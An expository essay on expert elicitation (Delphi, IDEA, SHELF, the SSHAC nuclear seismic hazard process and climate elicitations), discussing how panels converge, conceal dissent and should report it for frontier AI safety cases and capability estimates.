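Delphi lets experts revise their judgments, whereas averaging and performance weighting treat them as fixed. The experts answer anonymously, learn how the rest of the group answered, and answer again. Their answers usually move closer together, which is welcome if they learned something from each other but misleading if some of them just gave in to the group.

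Barrett and colleagues suggest a variation of Delphi for assigning probabilities to the claims in a frontier AI safety case, and *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) proposes Delphi for AI developers' most important decisions. But many of the experiments on Delphi are decades old and used students and general-knowledge questions.

### The RAND method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced the Delphi method in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. They asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many atomic bombs a devastating Soviet attack on the United States would take. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and later rounds narrowed them to between 167 and 360. Nobody could check whether the true number lay in the narrower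 range.

The work stayed secret for about a decade. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, then gave their aim as the "most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". A typical exercise goes like this:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone.
2. The organiser sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
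3. The experts answer again. Those outside the middle half give reasons.
4. The organiser edits the reasons and circulates them, and the experts answer once more. They may also write counterarguments.
5. The median of the last answers becomes the group's response.

Dalkey explains the purpose of each feature in *The Delphi Method* (1969). Anonymity limits the influence of dominant people, and controlled feedback keeps out irrelevant talk. The statistical summary reduces the pressure to conform, because the exercise can end without agreement. Dalkey expected that a significant spread of answers might remain at the end, and wrote in a footnote that the full distribution could serve decision-makers better. So the procedure does not require consensus, despite the aim stated in 1963.

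However, the third step puts the burden of explanation on the dissenters. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes inviting the experts outside the middle half to defend or re-evaluate their answers, while those inside it don't have to justify theirs. Anthropic's follow-up with five of its 16 survey respondents had the same asymmetry. In both cases, a dissenter can avoid further work by moving towards the majority.

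### Two ways to converge

Suppose the example panel goes through Delphi and ends in one of two ways:

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Last round, if evaluator 3 drifts to the majority | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Last round, if evaluator 3's reasons persuade the others | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The gap between the highest and lowest final answers is 0.15 in both cases, so the amount of convergence doesn't show whether the panel learned anything.

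Experimenters can test whether convergence comes from learning or conformity. On questions with known answers, learning should move people towards the truth, while conformity moves them towards the median, whether or not it is accurate. If a control group sees only numbers, arguments can't explain any convergence in that group. Experimenters could also feed back a false median, since anyone who moved towards it would be following the number.

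An evaluator who thinks the others are competent has reason to treat their answers as evidence and move toward the number reported for the group. But once everyone has done so, the answers are no longer independent, and their agreement is not further evidence that they are right.

### What changed the students' minds

In RAND's 1968 experiments, 14 groups of 11 to 30 people, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between the first two rounds, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Of the medians that changed, 64% improved, more than chance would easily explain. Dalkey noted, however, that the gain in accuracy was much less dramatic than the convergence of the answers.

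Much of the gain can occur without anyone learning a new fact. Dalkey divided the students into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts tended to be more accurate to begin with. Suppose the true answer is 100, five holdouts average 110 and five swingers average 200, so the group's mean is 155. If the swingers move towards that mean and average 160, the group's mean falls to 135, which is closer to the truth because the people who moved were the ones who had been further off.

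This works only if the panelists who keep their estimates are closer to the truth than those who change them. When evaluator 3 moves to 0.30 in the example, the panel's mean falls from 0.42 to 0.22. If evaluator 3 was the only one who saw the model complete a dangerous step, that move made the panel's estimate less accurate.

The distance between a student's answer and the median best predicted whether the student would change it. The chance of a change rose almost linearly with that distance, up to about twice the distance between the median and the quartile, and then became erratic. More students than expected moved exactly to the nearest quartile, one of the numbers they had just seen. Distance from the true answer had a much weaker effect. Dalkey described the two effects as a "pull of the median" and a pull of the true answer.

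Participants probably also learned something, or at least made better use of what they already knew. The whole group was more accurate than its holdouts in 94 cases on the first round and 125 on the second. Convergence towards the mean can't produce that increase, and Dalkey couldn't fully explain it.

His most useful result for a reader of expert verdicts is that feedback reduced the spread of the group's answers more than it reduced their error. In the first round, the group's average error rose in proportion to the spread, so wide disagreement was a sign of a large error. After feedback, the same spread went with a larger error, so someone who saw only the second-round spread would have expected the group to be more accurate than it was.

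### Adding reasons or facts

Dalkey tested whether sharing reasons made a group's answers more accurate. Students whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group's answers wrote down their reasons, which the organisers summarised for the group. A control group also went through three rounds but saw only numbers. The reasons did not make the answers more accurate. In an earlier experiment with reasons but no control group, accuracy peaked in the second round and then declined.

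This is weak evidence against sharing reasons in a safety review, because the controlled test had only 20 questions and a student's reason for a guess about African telephones probably contained little information. An evaluator who watched a model get past a laboratory obstacle, however, can tell the others something they don't know.

A later experiment supports that distinction. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) gave participants a relevant fact along with the usual median and quartiles. Accuracy rose significantly, and people changed more of their answers. A capability panel should therefore circulate test logs as well as opinions. The probabilistic Delphi described in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) similarly gives every expert a dossier of the relevant quantitative evidence before the first round.

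### Delphi against averages and meetings

Two of RAND's experiments compared questionnaires with face-to-face discussion. In the first, ten graduate students working as summer consultants formed two groups of five. Each group used questionnaires for half of the 20 questions and discussion for the other half. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus on seven. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about a quarter of the time, although a test based on ranks found a significant difference.

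In the second, 23 people answered alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, answered again, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. Feedback improved the median on eight questions and worsened it on four. The discussion improved it on nine and worsened it on eight. The discussion always came last, so the feedback may already have produced the easier improvements.

Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi was more accurate on 13 of them, and the students' own methods were more accurate on two. Afterwards the teams met to agree on answers to some of the questions. The Delphi groups got worse in seven of nine cases, while the others improved in six of nine. People who have already pooled their knowledge may gain little from a meeting, and having to agree may make their answers less accurate.

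In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright found that Delphi outperformed statistical groups, in which an analyst simply combines individual answers, in 12 studies and did worse in two, with two ties. It outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies and did worse in one, also with two ties. If the methods were equally good, Delphi would have a 0.6% chance of winning at least 12 of 14 untied studies and an 11% chance of winning at least five of six. The evidence that Delphi beats statistical groups is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beats discussion groups. These counts don't show how large either advantage is, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

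They also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original idea in ways that make the results hard to generalise. Armstrong (1999) pointed out that the few validation studies often left out the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell which parts of Delphi improve accuracy. For long-term forecasts, *Risk assessment at AGI companies* found only one study, which covered 30 years of predictions about the American mental health profession. Judging a safety case is a complex reasoning problem, and *BARD* (2020), which uses a form of Delphi to build probability models in groups, notes that nobody had tested the method on such problems.

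Sackman (1974) went much further in *Delphi Assessment*, calling conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. Rowe and Wright's count is evidence against part of this criticism, because Delphi seems to improve on averaging for short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities.

Dalkey defended the use of almanac questions, arguing that people don't know the answers but do know something relevant, and he reported that short-range predictions behaved much like them. Major accidents are a harder case because experiments need known answers, whereas real safety estimates go beyond the available data. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, argue that experts plausibly deserve special trust only where a cause is local and well understood, as when an engineer calculates whether a structure will hold.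 They think that good elicitation and combining several opinions help, but they found no evidence that complicated processing of the answers works better than simple combination.

### Twelve safety experts and three doubters

One experiment did use safety experts. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 people from several European countries to judge the probability that a safety function would fail when needed. The case came from a European nuclear research project. The experts gave their judgments in four phases:

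1. after a 20-minute presentation of the system
2. after asking for more information, which each received individually
3. after a presentation to the whole group of everything that anyone had received
4. after a "Delphi phase" in which they could discuss their decisions with each other

Three of the 12 were doubters, who gave the system a very high failure rate. The rest were about 90% confident that the probability of failure was below 1 in 100. Bloomfield and colleagues don't say whether the doubters changed their estimates. They give no results by phase, because their main purpose was to support a choice of probability curve for modelling such judgments.

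The design could have separated the effects of learning and conformity. Changes between the second and third phases would have come from shared evidence, and changes between the third and fourth from colleagues' opinions and arguments. However, the last phase was not Delphi in Dalkey's sense because the experts talked to each other openly, which a lone doubter might find harder than filling in a form.

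The results also show that a small doubt can greatly raise the average probability of failure. The confident experts thought the system's failure probability was probably below the limit of 0.01, but their average was 0.01. This can happen if, for instance, they gave a 90% chance to a failure probability of about 0.002 and a 10% chance to one of about 0.08, because the unlikely higher value then contributes most of the average.

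Bloomfield and colleagues also work out the worst case. If an expert will say only that the failure probability is below *y*, with confidence 1 − *x*, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as *x* + *y* − *xy*. For an expert who is 90% confident that the failure probability is below 0.01, that is 0.1 + 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.109.

Including the doubters would raise the average even further. Suppose each of the three put the failure probability at 0.1 and each of the other nine put it at 0.01. The average for all 12 would be 0.0325, more than three times the confident group's figure, while the median would stay at 0.01. An engineer who reported only the nine judgments, or only the median, would hide the difference between a system close to its target and one well outside it.

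### When to stop

The organiser of a Delphi exercise decides when to stop, and that choice can determine whether any dissent remains at the end. One option is to stop at consensus, such as when all the answers lie within 0.2 of each other. Both endings in the example meet that condition. Under this rule, a panel that remains split faces further rounds until its dissenters give in or leave.

Panelists may drop out between rounds, which can shift the group's average even if nobody changes their mind. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, lists a higher potential drop-out rate among the drawbacks of running several rounds. Suppose that on a panel of 30, 20 people say 0.20 and ten say 0.90, giving a mean of 0.43. If five of the ten lose patience and leave, the mean drops to 0.34.

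Another option is to stop once the answers are stable, however far apart they are. If only two of the 30 changed their answer in the latest round, the organiser could end the exercise and report two groups. Early users of Delphi occasionally saw answers gather around two values instead of one. The organiser should count the individuals who changed rather than just compare the totals, because two people who swap sides leave the totals unchanged.

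Many organisers fix the number of rounds in advance, and two or three are standard in probabilistic Delphi. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that a wide spread in the first round usually kept narrowing in later rounds. Because each round tends to remove some of the visible disagreement, the organiser needs to save the first answers. The same applies to real-time Delphi, the version *BARD* uses, which has no rounds and lets participants revise as soon as they see the others' answers.

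### Looking for dissent

The organiser can also keep going until nobody has a new objection. This is close to the aim of the policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff introduced in 1970. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes its purpose as generating opposing views on a topic. The method produces a set of positions with the arguments for and against each, which suits disagreements about values, such as how much risk from a model is acceptable.

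For safety cases, Barrett and colleagues recommend a "dialectical method", in which challengers have the explicit task of finding flaws in the developer's reasoning. Barrett and colleagues expect this to counter biases within the teams that build the system and write its safety case. The method produces defeaters even when everyone privately agrees with the developer. Challengers may therefore not believe the objections they raise, so a reader shouldn't count them as dissenters. A report would have to give the challengers' own verdicts separately.

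These variants are meant to improve the range of arguments, so accuracy scores like Dalkey's would not fully test them. A fairer experiment would be to plant a known flaw in several safety cases, then compare how often experts find it under each procedure and whether the final report still mentions it.

### Discussion without forced agreement

The IDEA protocol keeps the discussion but drops the search for consensus. Its name stands for four steps:

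1. *Investigate:* each expert studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. *Discuss:* the experts see each other's estimates and talk about them.
3. *Estimate:* each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. *Aggregate:* the analyst combines the second estimates, usually with equal weights.

Experts can do this by email or in a workshop. An evaluator who was outnumbered in the discussion can still give a private estimate of 0.90 afterwards, which is harder when the group has to announce a single answer.

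Experts using IDEA often give a quantity's lowest plausible value, its highest plausible value, their best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, cite evidence that this format reduces overconfidence compared with asking for fixed percentiles.

Dalkey's experiments had already suggested that ranges are worth collecting. When he asked students for their quartiles as well as a best guess, the combined distributions were about three times as wide as the spread of other groups' single guesses. Comparing only best guesses may therefore make a panel look more certain than its members are. In one group of 30 who gave ranges, the median improved on ten questions between rounds and worsened on only one, the best result in the series.

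Hemming and colleagues tested what performance weights add to IDEA by applying the scores of Cooke's classical model to an earlier exercise with 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The weights could improve the combined judgments, but nobody could count on this in advance. The researchers see the main benefit in checking the combined answer against known facts, whether the analyst uses performance weights or equal ones, and leave decision-makers to judge whether that is worth the time.

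According to their review, groups of five to 12 people usually achieve most of the gain from averaging. A group that size is reasonable for making an accurate estimate but small for finding a rare minority view, as the calculation for Anthropic's 16 respondents showed.

In the Sheffield method, or SHELF, experts also begin with private judgments and then discuss them with a facilitator, but they finish by agreeing on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. The experts don't have to adopt this view themselves.

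On the example panel, IDEA would return 0.42 if the discussion changed nobody's mind, and the analyst would still have the three private estimates. Under SHELF, the evaluators might agree that an impartial observer would say 0.50. To get there, evaluators 1 and 2 would have to decide how seriously an outsider should take evaluator 3's evidence, which averaging doesn't require. Seeking agreement also reintroduces the social pressures that Delphi was designed to avoid, and a reader who gets only the agreed distribution can't tell a compromise from a shared opinion. However, SHELF's standard forms record the private judgments, so a developer could publish them alongside the agreed distribution.

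RAND's comparisons give some reason to worry about answers that groups agree on, but the evidence is indirect because the students in those discussions had no trained facilitator and were looking for a single number, not a distribution.

### What a Delphi report shows its reader

If the example panel ends at 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, a report that gives only the final median will show 0.20. It would also show 0.20 if evaluator 3 had stayed at 0.90 or if all three had said 0.20 from the start. The report fails the first two tests because a reader can't tell a split panel from an unsure one or see how many evaluators dissented. On the third test, the median is still as insensitive to evaluator 3's own number as before, but it improves on a median taken without any exchange of reasons because evaluator 3 can change it by persuading a colleague.

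A report that includes the first-round answers and the reasons for them passes the first two tests, because the reader can see that two evaluators were near 0.2, that one was at 0.90, and what each relied on. The headline median is no more responsive than before, but the reader can judge whether it should be the headline figure.

The first answers can also exaggerate a dispute, for example if evaluator 3 had misread a log and withdrew the objection once someone pointed this out. The report therefore needs to show each evaluator's first and last answers side by side, with a reason for any change, so that readers can tell an evaluator who had misread the log from one who didn't want to hold up the group.

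Publishing reasons makes anonymity harder to keep. If only one evaluator tested the model's laboratory planning, colleagues will know who wrote an objection about that planning. RAND's organisers edited the reasons before circulating them. Editing can hide an author's style, but it also lets the organiser soften an objection, so the dissenter should approve the edited version before the organiser circulates it.

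## Case histories from nuclear safety and climate risk

In the 1980s, two groups of analysts asked earthquake experts about the same nuclear plants in the eastern United States and got very different results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did the other with money from power companies. Both produced hazard curves, which give the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given strength.

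Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, report that two expert panels produced mean hazard curves that differed significantly at most sites, while their medians were much closer. The difference had important implications for policy, and nobody found a completely satisfactory explanation. The episode is useful here because two expert panels seldom answer the same question.

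### One expert and the average

Livermore used 11 seismicity experts, who mapped where earthquakes start and estimated how often they occur, and five ground-motion experts, who supplied models of how shaking weakens with distance. Its analysts ran the calculation for all 55 pairings of a seismicity expert with a ground-motion expert and pooled the results. EPRI used six teams of geoscientists for the earthquake sources. For ground motion, a few people at a consulting company held workshops and then chose three models and their weights themselves.

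Accounts of the dispute often single out one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, whose model predicted much stronger shaking than the others' did. Budnitz and colleagues name nobody, but they write that in some studies a single outlier's indefensibly high probability had swamped everyone else's. Invented figures show how this happens. Suppose four experts put the yearly probability of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000, and only the fifth expert's answer varies:

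| Fifth expert | Mean of all five | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 100,000 |

In the last row, the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of the mean, so the mean would fall by only 4% if the other four experts lowered their estimates to zero. An equally extreme low estimate, as in the first row, barely changes the mean.

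The NRC later used a median when it set a standard for new plants. At 29 existing sites, the median yearly probability of shaking stronger than the plant's design earthquake was about 1 in 100,000, and new plants had to match that.

### What changed when Livermore asked again

Livermore consulted its experts again in 1992 and 1993. The NRC published the results in April 1994 in Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*. At a peak acceleration of 0.2 g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity), the estimated mean hazard fell by a factor of 5 to 30.

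Part of the fall came from a change in the questions. Seismologists describe the number of earthquakes, N, of about magnitude m with the formula log N = a − bm. In the 1980s Livermore had asked experts by questionnaire for a and b, with an uncertainty for each. But a describes the rate at magnitude 0, which few people have any feeling for. If an expert holds a fixed and lowers b from 0.9 to 0.8, the rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes goes up fivefold (10^0.7). If the expert instead holds the rate at magnitude 3.75 fixed, where records are good, the same change in b only doubles it (10^0.325).

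In the new interviews, Livermore showed the experts the historical record and asked directly for earthquake rates, with upper and lower bounds, at magnitude 3.75 and at a magnitude three quarters of the way from there to the largest possible one. Every expert's uncertainty shrank significantly, while the preferred values hardly changed. The new answers alone lowered the mean hazard estimate by a factor of about five.

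The mean can fall so far when nobody's best estimate has moved because hazard estimates are very skewed, so the unlikely high values contribute most of the mean. In a lognormal distribution, which is usually used for such quantities, the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread. If σ falls from 2 to 1 and the median stays the same, the mean falls from 7.4 times the median to 1.6 times.

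Livermore also questioned its ground-motion experts again, after a workshop on recent research. Their new answers lowered the mean by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. At some sites the new answers made no difference, so one expert's extreme model can't fully explain the high figures of 1989. Sobel reports that by 1993 the hazard no longer depended on whether the analysts merged the ground-motion models first or ran each expert's model separately.

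The new figures were closer to EPRI's, but the record is too short to show whether EPRI was right. If the true probability at each of the 69 sites were 1 in 100,000 a year, the whole group would average one such event about every 1,450 years. If the probability were ten times higher, the average would still be only one about every 145 years. The case does show how an elicitation can fail in use. A poorly chosen question inflated the experts' uncertainty, and the averaging turned that uncertainty into higher hazard estimates.

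Later estimates have risen instead. According to the NRC, preliminary results from the US Geological Survey in 2004 raised the figure from 1 in 100,000 to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new ground-motion modelling.

### The committee's answer

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. Its seven members, Budnitz and colleagues, concluded that such studies differed mainly because of their procedures, not their earth science. They wrote guidance on procedure instead of trying to work out which of the two studies was correct.

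The committee thought that earlier studies had confused the experts about which of three jobs they were doing. A *proponent* argues for one model. An *evaluator* weighs all the models, including rivals' models. An *integrator* estimates what the whole informed technical community would think. One person can do all three at different times, but has to know which one applies at the moment.

In the fullest version of the process, the experts on a panel first study the same data, hear the proponents, question each other and give their own estimates as evaluators. Each then estimates what the wider community would conclude if everyone in it had the same information. A small team called the technical facilitator/integrator runs the discussions and assembles the final distribution, which must represent "the center, the body, and the range" of informed opinion.

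The experts only have to agree on a fair picture of how opinion in their field is spread, which Budnitz and colleagues found much easier than agreeing on the answer. In a trial workshop, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could use only one, but gave very similar weights to the models in the full set.

That result is attractive, but it can hide disagreement from the reader. Suppose the three members of the example panel finished this process giving two thirds of the weight to the case for "does not cross", which puts the probability of crossing at 0.175, and one third to the case for "crosses", which puts it at 0.90. All three would then report 0.42. Each evaluator would still be weighing two conflicting cases, but anyone who saw only the final numbers would think the panel was unanimous and unsure. The report would therefore have to print the competing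 cases and their weights. Budnitz and colleagues do ask for full documentation of the experts' estimates and reasoning.

The integrator must also challenge any expert whose range is narrower than the spread of the panel's answers. This is a sensible check on overconfidence, but it pushes a dissenter with unusually good evidence towards a wider range.

### How much weight an outlier deserves

The committee defined an outlier as an expert whose view is far from the rest of the panel's *and* who cannot support it with data or reasoning that the others accept. One earlier study had included an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would occur across a whole region of the United States.

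Equal weighting gives an outlier on a panel of five a fifth of the total weight. In *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) argue that the panel is only a sample of the expert community. If the outlier agrees that no more than one specialist in a hundred would share the view, a weight of 1/100 represents the community better than 1/5. In the last row of the table above, this change would lower the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000. On the example panel, giving evaluator 3 a weight of 1/100 would lower the probability of crossing from 0.42 to 0.18.

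This works well when an expert has an eccentric reading of evidence the whole field has seen, but badly when the expert has new evidence, such as an evaluator who alone saw a model get past a laboratory obstacle. The committee's definition offers some protection, since this evaluator could point to the evidence, but the other panel members and the integrator decide whether it is good enough.

The choice of which experts to check is also biased. Budnitz and colleagues advise against spending time on outliers who barely affect the result, such as experts whose hazard estimates are lower than average. Low estimates hardly move a mean, as the table shows, so in practice the experts who have to defend how representative they are will mostly be those who see more danger than their colleagues.

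The committee expected unequal weights to be rare, and it allowed integrators to use no fixed weights at all. In its example, two experts differ because A finds a piece of evidence convincing and B thinks it irrelevant. The integrator studies both arguments and concludes that the evidence probably has no bearing on very low values but can't be dismissed for moderate ones. The integrator then draws a curve that follows B's at very low values and moves towards A's at moderate ones. The experts can object before the integrator publishes the curve, the reasons for it and the two original curves. Readers can then see the disagreement, its cause and how the integrator handled it, which none of the formulas in the earlier sections fully shows.

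### Study levels, later use and criticism

Few projects can afford a full panel for every question, so the committee defined four levels of study:

| Level | Who takes part | Who makes the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator reads the literature | The integrator |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and other specialists | The integrator |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together to debate | The integrator |
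| 4 | A panel of evaluators debates and gives formal estimates | The facilitator/integrator, from the panel's estimates |

A developer could do the same in a safety case, using a literature review for uncontroversial claims and a panel for the one or two that decide the outcome. The committee's criteria for moving up a level were how much the issue affects the result, how complex it is, and how much experts disagree about it.

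In its *Summary and Conclusions*, the National Research Council panel that reviewed the guidance credited it with "substantial contributions" to the field. The panel also observed that most of the guidance covered how to elicit and combine opinions, and much less of it covered how to calculate a hazard from them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since issued successor guidance. The best-known American application is a model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States, which the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI published jointly in January 2012. EPRI describes it as a Level 3 study that included diverse interpretations from the wider technical community.

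After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC asked nuclear plants to re-evaluate their earthquake hazard with the model, according to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*. The model used data on earthquakes as far back as 1568, and its sponsors expected it to give higher hazard estimates than earlier models.

One obvious criticism of the process is its cost. Budnitz and colleagues had in mind sponsors who could spend a million dollars or more, and the NRC notes that higher levels are more complex and more expensive. A nuclear site stays in place for decades, and the committee hoped results would remain stable for five to ten years. A frontier AI model may be obsolete within months, which could easily be before a Level 4 study ends.

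The more serious criticism is that the result depends so heavily on the integrator. At Levels 1 to 3, one person or small team estimates the spread of opinion in a whole field, and no panel submits separate distributions that a reader could compare with the result. The committee saw this as an advantage, because responsibility in earlier studies had been too diffuse, and it recommended independent reviewers who follow the work as it happens. But an integrator who works for the developer has the same conflict of interest as the developer. The committee's test of success was that different groups following the guidance should get comparable results. One way to check this is to have a second team judge the same question and to publish both answers. Livermore and EPRI did this more or less by accident, and it revealed problems that neither study would have revealed alone.

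### Hundreds of judgments for five reactors

The NRC had meanwhile used experts on a much larger scale in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150. The report estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants, which required hundreds of quantities that nobody could measure, such as the pressure at which a reactor's containment building would burst.

The method averaged the experts' probability curves for each question, giving every expert equal weight. Budnitz and colleagues point out that the experts' reasons played no part in this step, except perhaps to lend legitimacy to the individual curves. The supporting volumes printed individual experts' curves and reasoning, so a persistent reader could find out where the experts had split. But the headline risk figures for each plant combined hundreds of these averages and did not show the disagreement.

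Reviewers of the 1987 draft criticised how the NRC's contractors had chosen and questioned the experts. For the final version, the contractors repeated the exercise with more varied panels, written justifications and training in probability.

In the early work on the Peach Bottom plant, experts divided their probability among five possible failure pressures. The analysts took this to mean that one of the five was the true pressure and that nobody yet knew which. But the experts had discussed at length whether the failure pressure might vary, and according to the study, each "had a somewhat different interpretation" of what they were being asked for. The group finally decided that the random variation was generally small and left it out.

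The distinction can greatly change the answer in an AI evaluation. Suppose an expert gives a 0.3 probability that a model will provide a workable plan for an attack. If the expert means "I am 30% sure that it can do this reliably", an attacker who tries ten times still has a 30% chance. If the expert means "it succeeds in about 30% of attempts", and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 97%. Two experts who both write 0.3 may therefore disagree widely, but the average of their answers is still 0.3 and doesn't show the disagreement.

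### Printing the experts side by side

Climate researchers often reported their experts' judgments separately instead of combining them. In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 American climate scientists, including each one's probability distribution for how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. The distributions, printed side by side, showed that most of the scientists expected a few degrees of warming and that one was confident of well under one degree.

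A later study with a similar design is closer to a capability threshold. In 2007, Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues, including Morgan and Keith, reported 12 experts' estimates of the probability that the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, would collapse if the world warmed by 4°C by 2100. Eight gave a probability clearly above zero, and three of these put it above 40%. The other four saw little or no danger. Any single number would have hidden this disagreement.

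In a 1996 essay, Keith argued against combining expert judgments, mainly because the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Experts are not random draws from a distribution centred on the truth. If a panel gains ten scientists who all trained on the same model, its average moves towards that model even though nobody has learned anything about the climate. Keith's view conflicts with the SSHAC approach, which aims to represent the community of experts, and Budnitz and colleagues thought their principles applied to climate change too.

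Morgan repeated the advice in a 2014 article on the use and abuse of expert elicitation. He argued that when experts hold different models of how the world works, analysts should analyze the decision separately under each model to see whether the difference affects the choice. Often it doesn't, so there is no need to combine the experts' judgments. If it does, the decision-maker should know that the choice depends on which model is right.

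Keeping experts' analyses separate can be better than averaging their estimates. In the section on averaging, evaluators A and B both put the probability of harm at 0.045, but for opposite reasons. If A is right that the model is incapable, safety depends little on the safeguards, but if B is right that it is capable, safety depends entirely on them. A developer could see this from two separate analyses but not from the shared figure.

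### Somebody combines them anyway

This advice is hard to follow because decisions can rarely be split up. A plant has one foundation, and a developer either releases a model or doesn't. An official who has to act on three distributions will combine them somehow, probably without recording the method.

We can work out roughly what weights the official must have used. In the decision problem from the section on averaging, stronger safeguards carry a loss of 1 unit, and an unprotected release of a model that crosses the threshold carries a loss of *L*. Suppose *L* is 4 and the official, having read all three verdicts, stays with the standard safeguards. An official trying to minimise expected loss would do this only if they put the probability of crossing below 0.25. Evaluators 1 and 2 average 0.175 and evaluator 3 says 0.90, so evaluator 3's weight, *w*, must satisfy 0.175 + 0.725*w* < 0.25,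 which makes *w* less than about 0.10. The official has given the dissenter less than a third of an equal share without having to defend that choice, and perhaps without realising it.

When a formula for combining judgments is published, readers can at least criticize its weights. That seems to justify calculating a combined figure, but not publishing it alone. The Livermore analysts calculated the hazard for each pair of experts before they pooled anything, so publishing the separate results would have added little more than extra pages. The ice-sheet study described earlier led with a pooled estimate but included individual scores and answers in its supporting material. When only a few experts are involved, their separate results could go next to the headline figure instead.

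Side-by-side reporting is practical for one important quantity and a dozen experts, but hardly for the hundreds of quantities in NUREG-1150. It also gives an unfounded opinion as much space as a well-founded one, so readers need the experts' reasons as well as their curves.

### Whether the judgments are worth combining

All these methods assume that the experts know something relevant. Rae and Alexander reviewed the evidence for this assumption in safety work, where analysts use expert judgment most for major accidents because there is so little data on them. They see three ways an expert might forecast better than anyone else: having private information, understanding the causes, or being unusually good at forecasting in general.

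Private information helps less than one might expect. In an experiment designed around the kind of mortality risks they handled at work, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people. General forecasting skill exists, but it can be identified only by past performance, and rare disasters provide too few cases. Understanding of causes is the most promising of the three, but it soon stops helping. Rae and Alexander note that predicting how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect the temperature is a very different kind of task from predicting how governments will respond.

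The main problem is a lack of feedback. People become good at judgments when they soon find out whether they were right. Safety engineers often have to judge whether a system will fail less often than some very low target, and nobody will ever observe enough operation to check. Rae and Alexander conclude that an expert who gives a probability in such a case is endorsing the design and the process behind it, although the number looks like a measurement.

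They accept that averaging can help. The average estimate is never further from the truth than the experts are on average, and it is closer when the true value lies between their estimates, which they call bracketing, because the errors partly cancel. This applies to quantities such as a failure pressure. It doesn't apply in the same way to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model crosses a threshold, because every probability lies on the same side of the truth. If the example panel's model does cross, the three evaluators miss by 0.85, 0.80 and 0.10, which averages 0.58, and their mean of 0.42 also misses by 0.58. Averaging still helps if large errors count for more than small ones, as they do when analysts square them, but the gain is less automatic than for quantities.

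Rae and Alexander put more trust in disagreement itself. If independent experts differ widely, the uncertainty must be at least as large as their disagreement, and outsiders shouldn't be confident in any aggregate. An elaborate procedure can hide this by making a result look more reliable without making it more accurate. The SSHAC process may have this problem, since nobody has been able to score its hazard curves, but it also requires written reasons, which is close to what Rae and Alexander recommend. They want risk assessments to rely less on a number and to describe the sources of danger, the safeguards and the quality of the evidence.

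This suggests asking a capability panel questions that its experts have had a chance to learn to answer. A virologist who has seen hundreds of experiments fail can probably tell whether a model's troubleshooting advice would fix one, but has never had any feedback on how often people with such advice go on to cause an epidemic.

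## Panels of experts and of AI models estimating AI risk

Despite this lack of feedback, researchers have begun to estimate how much AI would help real attackers by asking panels of human experts or of AI models answering in the role of experts.

### One workshop, two answers

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. The researchers described the model by the hardest task it could reliably solve in Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks that records how long the fastest human team took on each. The experts considered five tasks in order of difficulty. They all started from the same baseline, professional forecasters' estimate of a 25% chance of success without AI.

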